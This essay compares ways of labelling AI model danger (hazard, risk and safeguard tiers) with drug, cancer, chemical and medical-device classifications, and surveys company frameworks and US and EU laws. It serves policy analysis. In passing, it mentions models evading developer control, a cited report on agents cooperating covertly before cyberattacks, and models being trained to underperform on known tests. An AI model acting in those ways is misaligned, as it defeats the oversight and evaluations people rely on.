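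This is good evidence that a drug's legal class is a poor guide to its harm. The scores alone can't show that the law has the order wrong, because the experts judged harm in a country where heroin was illegal and shops sold alcohol. Alcohol harms other people partly because so many people drink. The German paper suggests that the number of users probably raised alcohol's score, and that smoking bans may have lowered nicotine's by reducing how many people smoke.

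These scores therefore include the effects of exposure and of existing controls, which makes them closer to risk labels than to hazard labels. If a strictly controlled drug has a low score, the controls may be working or may never have been needed. Similarly, if Heron ran for five years behind strong filters and nobody used it in an attack, a regulator could not tell from that record whether the filters were needed.

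### Processed meat beside tobacco

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of WHO, puts substances and habits into Group 1 if they cause cancer in humans, Group 2A if they probably do, Group 2B if they possibly do, and Group 3 if the evidence is insufficient to tell. *Mind the uncertainties*, a study of what the Swedish public believes about cancer risks, points out that the groups reflect the strength of the evidence. They look like hazard grades but don't indicate how large the risk is or how much exposure it takes.

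In 2015, IARC put processed meat in Group 1, which already contained tobacco, and red meat in Group 2A. The mass media spread the news immediately, according to *Communicating Risk Regarding Food Consumption*. Because processed meat and tobacco were in the same group, people could easily think they were equally dangerous, and WHO had to explain that they were not. Estimates that WHO cited at the time attributed about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide to diets high in processed meat and about 1 million to tobacco.

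IARC based its decision on more than 800 studies. That is a good reason to be confident that processed meat causes cancer, whether the effect is large or tiny.

AI ratings can mislead people in the opposite way. Processed meat is in the top group because there is strong evidence that it poses a fairly small danger, while Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because the evidence about a possible catastrophe was inconclusive. In both cases, people who see only the label are likely to assume that someone has demonstrated a large danger. An AI rating that included its status, such as "High, not ruled out", would at least separate the size of the danger from the strength of the evidence.

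### When readers treat a hazard as a risk

Some experimental evidence suggests that careless headlines are not the only cause of the confusion. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a review for the European Food Safety Authority, describes a study in which Freudenstein and colleagues gave people short texts about mobile phones and health. Some texts were written as a hazard identification, which covers only whether something could cause harm. Others were written as risk assessments, which also cover how likely the harm is. Most people understood the text as a risk assessment, whichever version they read.

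One explanation in the review is that the hazard texts often contained the word "risk". OpenAI's December 2025 post also used the word, and developers could avoid it. Another possibility is that people assume, as a mental shortcut, that a hazard is a risk. Someone who reads that phones are "possibly carcinogenic" may then conclude that phones cause cancer, without considering how much exposure it would take. If the shortcut is the main cause, more careful wording will help only a little.

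The review also reports on a course by Oyarzabal and Rowe that taught food industry workers a standard method of hazard analysis. Before the training, fewer than a third correctly answered questions about what "hazard" and "risk" meant, even though their work depended on the distinction. Afterwards, they rated their own understanding more highly, but self-assessment is weak evidence of learning.

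Both findings suggest that many people will read "High capability" as "high risk", even when a company words its announcement well. Neither study tested a safeguard label, so the findings don't show that people would understand one better. Readers could also take "Level 3" to mean "high risk", as Axios seems to have done.

### Printing the danger and the precaution

Makers of chemicals avoid choosing between the two kinds of label by printing both. Under the Globally Harmonized System, a United Nations scheme that many countries have adopted, a bottle of a highly poisonous liquid might have these elements:

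- a skull and crossbones, with the signal word "Danger"
- a hazard statement, "Fatal if swallowed"
- precautionary statements, such as "Store locked up" and "Wash hands thoroughly after handling"

The hazard statement on a chemical label is based on tests or other evidence about the chemical, so it should be the same wherever the bottle goes. The precautions depend more on who will handle the chemical and how. Because the two are separate, a firefighter can find the danger and a warehouse worker can find the instructions without having to work out one from the other. Authorities can also revise the storage advice without suggesting that the chemical has become less toxic.

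Both statements use ordinary words, so a reader does not need to know where "Danger" falls on a scale. A similar label for Heron might read "Can help a novice make a biological weapon. Keep behind identity checks and answer filters." That label would be hard to mistake for praise or a promise of safety.

A chemical label gives the hazard and the required protection, such as "Store locked up", but not whether that protection is in place. It leaves that to the people who have the bottle, who can check the cupboard. Users of an online AI service can't check its safeguards, so an AI label in this style would also need to list which safeguards are running and who last confirmed it.

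### A direct test of AI labels

News reports can't show which kind of label misleads people more, because the reports on ASL-3 and on OpenAI's ratings concern different models, companies and dates. They are also examples of mistakes, with no count of how many people understood the same labels correctly.

A randomized experiment could make a fair comparison. Researchers would write one short notice about Heron and attach a safeguard label, a hazard label, both labels, or a plain description in the style of a chemical label. Each participant would see one version and answer the same questions:

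- What could Heron do without its safeguards?
- How likely is it to cause serious harm as released?
- Are the required safeguards running?
- May the company release it?

The possible answers would have to include "The notice doesn't say," because that would be correct for some versions. Without that option, the researchers would push people into the misreadings they were trying to measure.

If half of the people who saw one label answered a question correctly, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or nearly 1,600 for all four, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40% with another label. They should also run the test separately with officials and with people who buy software for companies, whose mistakes could do more harm than a casual reader's.

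Since most people meet these labels through the news, the researchers could add a stage with journalists. Each journalist would get one version of the notice and write a headline for it, and other participants would answer the questions after seeing only the headline. This would show how often "capability" is reported or understood as "risk", and whether "Level 3" is conveyed more accurately.

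## Which labels laws and other companies have adopted

Companies and lawmakers have chosen their labels without such an experiment. Most developers grade either what a model can do or the risk it poses, and few grade the safeguards. US state laws on advanced AI largely avoid the choice. They select developers by size and let each one define its own levels.

### Twelve company frameworks

Bengio and colleagues summarize the frameworks of 12 developers, in versions current in 2025. The tiers grade capability in five of the frameworks, risk in five and safeguards in two.

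| What the tiers grade | Developers and their terms |
|---|---|
| Capability | OpenAI (High and Critical capability); Google DeepMind (Critical Capability Levels); Amazon and Magic (Critical Capability Thresholds); xAI (scores on public tests of dangerous abilities) |
| Risk | Meta (Moderate to Critical); Microsoft (Low to Critical); NVIDIA (model risk scores from 1 to 5); Cohere (likelihood and severity of harm); Naver (low risk, risk identified, high risk) |
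| Safeguards | Anthropic (AI Safety Levels); G42 (levels of mitigation) |

Cohere's risk tiers reflect how likely and how severe harm would be in the setting where someone uses the model, so one model could fall into several tiers. NVIDIA's risk scores mainly determine how much internal scrutiny a model gets. For a score of 1 or 2, engineers document the test results. For a 4, the head of a business unit has to approve a detailed risk assessment, and for a 5, a committee independent of the unit has to approve it.

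The two safeguard schemes are easy to mistake for risk schemes. Bengio and colleagues describe ASL-1 as "no significant catastrophic risk" and ASL-3 as "substantially increased catastrophic misuse risk", although the version of Anthropic's policy they summarize had already limited the levels to safeguards. They also list G42's levels under the heading "Risk Levels", though they mostly describe the protections at each level. A reader who relied on these descriptions would count five capability schemes, seven risk schemes and no safeguard schemes.

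The count is weak evidence that grading danger works better. Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, so they needed a way to grade danger whatever they thought of safeguard labels. Anthropic needed one too, and listed its capability thresholds separately from its safeguard levels. It stopped defining new levels in February 2026, so G42 may be the only one of the 12 companies that still plans around a full set of safeguard levels.

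### What "High" obliges a company to do

Several developers use the same words for their tiers but attach different duties to them.

| Developer | What follows from "High" | What follows from "Critical" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards and security controls | No further development until the company has specified suitable safeguards |
| Microsoft | Further review and mitigations | Further review and mitigations |
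| Meta | No release | No further development |
| Naver | No deployment | No such tier |

Meta and OpenAI use the label "High" for different things. In Meta's framework, it describes the risk that remains after safeguards, so refusing to release the model is a natural response. In OpenAI's, it describes a capability, and the company still has to find out whether its safeguards are good enough. A customer who knew only Meta's framework would therefore think OpenAI had broken a rule by releasing a model rated High.

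A law that simply banned "High" models would therefore affect these companies very differently and give each of them a reason to rename its tiers.

### State laws in the US

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It uses thresholds for computation and revenue, neither of which measures danger. It covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply only to those that, with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

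These large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law allows "multiple-tiered thresholds" but doesn't require tiers, and it leaves the developer to choose both the thresholds and the safeguards.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The law does not define any levels.

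The minimum harm that California law counts as catastrophic is far below the thousands of casualties, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, on which OpenAI bases its High and Critical thresholds. A danger could therefore be catastrophic under California law but too small to affect OpenAI's ratings.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows a similar plan. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year.

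These laws apply to developers based on their size, and each developer then sets its own thresholds. An auditor in Illinois could tell the public whether a company had followed its framework, but the company could pass the audit even if the framework set the thresholds too high.

How much the laws achieve will depend partly on how officials apply them. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

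### Fines for breaking a company's own rules

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A court could easily tell whether a company had kept a promise to test a model every six months, but would have much more trouble with a promise to test "as appropriate".

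Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%, so the companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by copying one another.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the companies' frameworks may be more useful to companies improving their own practices than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

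The scores show whether a commitment is in writing, which is weak evidence of how good it is or whether the company keeps it. Anthropic had the best-known safeguard label and the highest score, but this is also weak evidence about labels, because the criteria cover many other things, such as who makes decisions and who audits them.

Fining companies for breaking their own rules can also discourage them from writing clear ones. Suppose one company promises to withdraw Heron within 48 hours if its filters fail, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both companies' filters fail and they leave their models online for a week, California could fine the first company but would struggle to fine the second. The first company's lawyers would then probably suggest vaguer wording for the next version of its rules.

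SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. This makes it harder to quietly change what a level means. The law also bars materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company said its level-3 protections were running when it knew they were not, the state could sue it even if the state had never defined level 3.

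### Two kinds of "risk" in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies the label "high-risk" to systems with certain uses, such as sorting job applications, grading students or controlling parts of the electricity supply. The label also covers AI used as a safety component in some regulated products. A system's intended purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

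The Act has a separate category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold.

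A simple tool for screening job applications can therefore be "high-risk", while a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon may not be. If Heron were a general chatbot, its capabilities would put it in the systemic-risk category. If an employer then built a recruitment tool on it, that tool would be high-risk. A reader who assumes the two terms belong to one scale will probably rank them wrongly.

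Developers of systemic-risk models can show that they comply by signing the EU's code of practice. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories have to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The code names four risks to cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer has to define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. This is the closest any major law or code has come to requiring a hazard label, but each developer still decides where one tier ends and the next begins.

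For security, the code instead calls for developers to set a goal that names the attackers their protections should stop, including insiders and groups outside government. RAND also defined its security levels by the attackers they should stop, but the code leaves the choice of goal largely to developers. An appendix lists specific measures, such as keeping a register of every place that holds a copy of the weights. Developers may replace most of these measures with alternatives that achieve the same objective.

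| Law | What brings a developer or system under it | Who defines the levels of danger |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations, and revenue above $500 million for most duties | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier development and revenue above $500 million | The developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Being a large frontier developer | The developer |
| EU AI Act, "high-risk" | Mainly the intended use | Legislators, who list the uses |
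| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | Advanced capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | The developer, within the code of practice |

South Korea also regulates by use. Bengio and colleagues describe its requirements for "high-impact" systems in critical sectors. China has taken a different approach by issuing guidance on risk. National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks by whether they come from the technology itself, from how people use it, or from its wider effects, and has an appendix on how to grade them. The committee prepared it under the guidance of China's internet regulator.

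### Computing power as a trigger

The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor measure of danger, but anyone with the training records can calculate it. Engineers commonly estimate the number of operations as 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. If Heron had 400 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would have taken about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU would presume that it posed a systemic risk, but California would not count it as a frontier model.

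As training methods improve, the threshold also stops corresponding to the same level of ability. Suppose developers needed half as much computing power each year to reach the same ability. Matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years and about 6 × 10²⁴ in four, which is below both thresholds.

Revenue has a similar weakness. If a rich company and a nearly bankrupt one each trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, California would require a safety framework only from the rich one, even though the other would probably guard its model less well.

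These faults matter less if the compute threshold only determines who has to investigate. A law can safely require tests for a harmless model, at some cost to its developer. The main danger is that a powerful model falls below the threshold, and a legislature can reduce that danger by setting the threshold low and revising it. The threshold becomes misleading if people treat it as the result of the investigation and assume that models below it are safe.

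### A federal framework the public can't read

The US government has started to set its own criteria for capabilities. In August 2026, the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to release the framework publicly.

There are reasons to keep some of this secret. A precise account of which kinds of help with a pathogen are dangerous could guide an attacker, and a developer that knew the exact test questions could train a model to do badly on them.

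If the government keeps a threshold secret, nobody outside it can use that threshold to interpret a rating. A hospital could learn that a model had passed the government's evaluation but not whether the evaluation covered attacks on hospitals. A state legislature couldn't adopt the threshold in its own law, and researchers couldn't tell if officials relaxed it under pressure from a company.

A government could publish a threshold, such as "gives a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon", while keeping its test tasks secret, much as driving examiners publish the rules of the road but not the test route. The public couldn't check the result, but they would know what the government had tested for.

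The White House has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose their auditors before the standards are ready.

### Bills in Congress

Congress had not settled on any kind of label by early December 2026. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" for AI developers. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

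A duty of this kind resembles a requirement for a safety case, because the developer has to justify its precautions and no level determines in advance which ones are enough. The duty adapts easily to new dangers, but a developer may not learn what "reasonable" means until an official or a court rejects its reasons.

The next month, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed something closer to a mapping rule. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) says that NIST, the federal standards agency, would write measurable, risk-based standards, with safeguards proportionate to the risk. Systems that showed dangerous capabilities would get closer review, and no covered model could go on sale or online until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards. Cantwell also wants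 separate standards for open models, whose developers can't add filters or withdraw access once people have downloaded the weights.

By December, three detailed bills were competing. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

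| Bill | Who would test the models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set federal safety standards and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Require approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Set no binding federal safety standards |

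As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the bills rely on tests, standards and permission to release, and don't set numbered levels of danger or protection. A regulator could add levels later when it wrote the standards. Under a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, "approved" could become the label most people know, but people couldn't learn from it what the model could do or how its developer protected it.

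Applying the SAFE AI Act would involve measuring both capabilities and safeguards. The act would let CAISI, the government's AI testing center, limit "the rate of growth in capabilities", which requires a way to measure them, and mandate "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which is a safeguard. Most of the act's provisions would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately.

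### A proposal for a national hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, comes closest to giving AI an official hazard label. It argues that AI has no "common measuring stick", so a few developers write their own. It proposes that government agencies define a set of hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires.

NIST would develop the levels with the Energy Department's national laboratories and with defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies. They would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

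Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, much as bank examiners work inside large banks. They would have full access to the models and facilities, and would check whether the safeguards matched each model's risk. The hazard level, the required safeguards and the examiners' findings would give the government all three parts of a label such as "hazard C, requires 3, has 2". The proposal doesn't say whether the public would see the findings.

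The proposal cites as precedents the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories, which grade danger, and the CDC's biosafety levels, which grade protection. Using both makes sense because the proposal needs a scale for the hazard and a description of the protection. But the biosafety precedent is also a reason for caution, because the WHO found that laboratories skipped their own assessments when they could go straight from one number to another.

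Six months also looks very short, given that Anthropic still couldn't specify its tests after using thresholds for more than two years. The break-in at Hugging Face could help calibrate the levels of a scale for cyberattacks or loss of control, but no comparable incident exists for an AI-assisted biological weapon, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the scale.

Officials could still publish rough levels in six months and refine them later. Even a rough public scale would keep "High" from meaning different things at OpenAI and Meta. It would also mean that the companies that have to pay for the safeguards no longer define the levels.

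### Medical devices named after their controls

The US system for medical devices is the clearest legal precedent for labeling by required protections. Since 1976, federal law has sorted devices into three classes, each named after the controls its devices need.

| Class and legal name | What the maker typically has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, general controls | Register with the regulator, follow good manufacturing practice and report problems | Tongue depressor |
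| II, special controls | Meet the general controls, plus measures for that type of device, such as performance standards or special labels | Powered wheelchair |
| III, premarket approval | Meet the general controls and prove safety and effectiveness before selling the device | Implanted pacemaker |

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigns each type of device to a class, with advice from expert panels. A device goes in class I if general controls are enough to give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. It goes in class II if general controls aren't enough, but the agency knows enough to write special controls that would be. It goes in class III if neither set of controls can be shown to give that assurance and the device supports life, is important for preventing harm to health, or presents a potentially unreasonable risk of injury.

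The FDA therefore considers both how dangerous a device is and what it knows about controlling that danger. A hazardous device can be in class II if engineers understand the hazard well and a standard deals with it. A new type of device goes into class III automatically, even if it seems fairly harmless, unless its maker persuades the FDA that lesser controls would be enough. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

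The FDA's medical device classes specify regulatory controls, but the FDA itself also explains them to manufacturers as levels of risk, with class I the lowest and class III the greatest. That summary is reasonable for most devices but misleading for a new, fairly safe device that is in class III by default.

The FDA can also change a device's class when it learns more. In 2016, it moved surgical mesh used to repair pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina from class II to class III after many reports of injuries. In 2019, it ordered the remaining makers to stop selling the mesh because they had not shown that it was safe and effective enough. The mesh had been just as dangerous when it was in class II. Its original class reflected the agency's mistaken belief that class II controls were sufficient.

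The 1976 law called class II "performance standards", but writing a standard for each type of device was so slow that the FDA had completed almost none by 1990. Congress then renamed the class "special controls" and gave the agency a wider choice of measures. Legislators who write ASL-3 into a statute could face a similar problem. If the legal name refers to a particular safeguard that proves impractical, they may have to amend the law.

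A medical device class has legal force because the FDA writes the rules, assigns the class and can keep a class III device off the market. Anthropic did the equivalent of all three for its own models. Medical devices are also easier to assess than general-purpose models. A wheelchair has an intended use, so the FDA can assess whether it is safe for that use, while people use a general-purpose model for many different things. Makers of class III devices can usually run trials on patients, but nobody can run a trial to see whether Heron's users build a biological weapon.

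Another part of the system would be risky to copy. Makers bring most new class II devices to market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. An AI developer might similarly argue that each new model is much like the last. If regulators agreed each time, and each model were 10% more capable than the one before, the tenth successor would be about 2.6 times as capable as the original (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6) without anyone having examined it afresh.

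### Lists of safeguards or thresholds of danger in law

A list of required safeguards gives companies legal certainty. If a law requires a second person to approve every request for access to the weights, a company knows what to build and an inspector knows what to check. A company that has met the requirements may also have a stronger defence in court. But this certainty also encourages companies to do no more than the list requires, and attackers can change their methods before the legislature updates it. Anthropic replaced many of the specific ASL-3 controls after a year, which is faster than most legislatures amend their laws.

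The EU's code addresses this well in its security rules, which set an objective and list measures for meeting it, but let developers substitute equally good ones. The drawback is that someone has to judge whether the substitutes are as good. A small company can avoid that argument by following the list.

A threshold based on danger can last longer. "Gives a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon" will still describe something worth preventing in ten years, even if developers' filters change. But the law then depends on whoever tests the models. Developers have an interest in the result, and independent testers may depend on developers' fees. A government tester avoids both problems but needs enough staff. If five companies each released eight models a year, an agency with three teams, each needing six weeks per model, could test about 26 of the 40. The law would have to specify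 whether the other 14 had to wait or could be released untested.

Stelling and colleagues describe an ideal in which, when an indicator of risk reaches a set threshold, an indicator of how well the safeguards work must reach a matching threshold. The law would then require safeguards to achieve a certain level of effectiveness, and that level would rise with the risk.

In the earlier example, Heron without safeguards would lead to 0.02 attacks a year, assuming each would-be attacker had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If a regulator tolerated 0.0001 attacks a year, Heron's safeguards would have to stop 99.5% of attempts (1 − 0.0001 ÷ 0.02). If the next model doubled each attacker's chance of success, the requirement would rise to 99.75% without any change to the law.

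Such a rule would not go out of date when filters improved, and a company would know exactly what it had to achieve. It would also make the tolerated risk public, which legislators may find uncomfortable because they would have to defend accepting more than zero attacks. A harder problem is that testers can't safely measure the 1 in 10,000 figure. Until someone finds a credible way to estimate it, a legislature could write the formula into law but would have to let an official choose its most important number.
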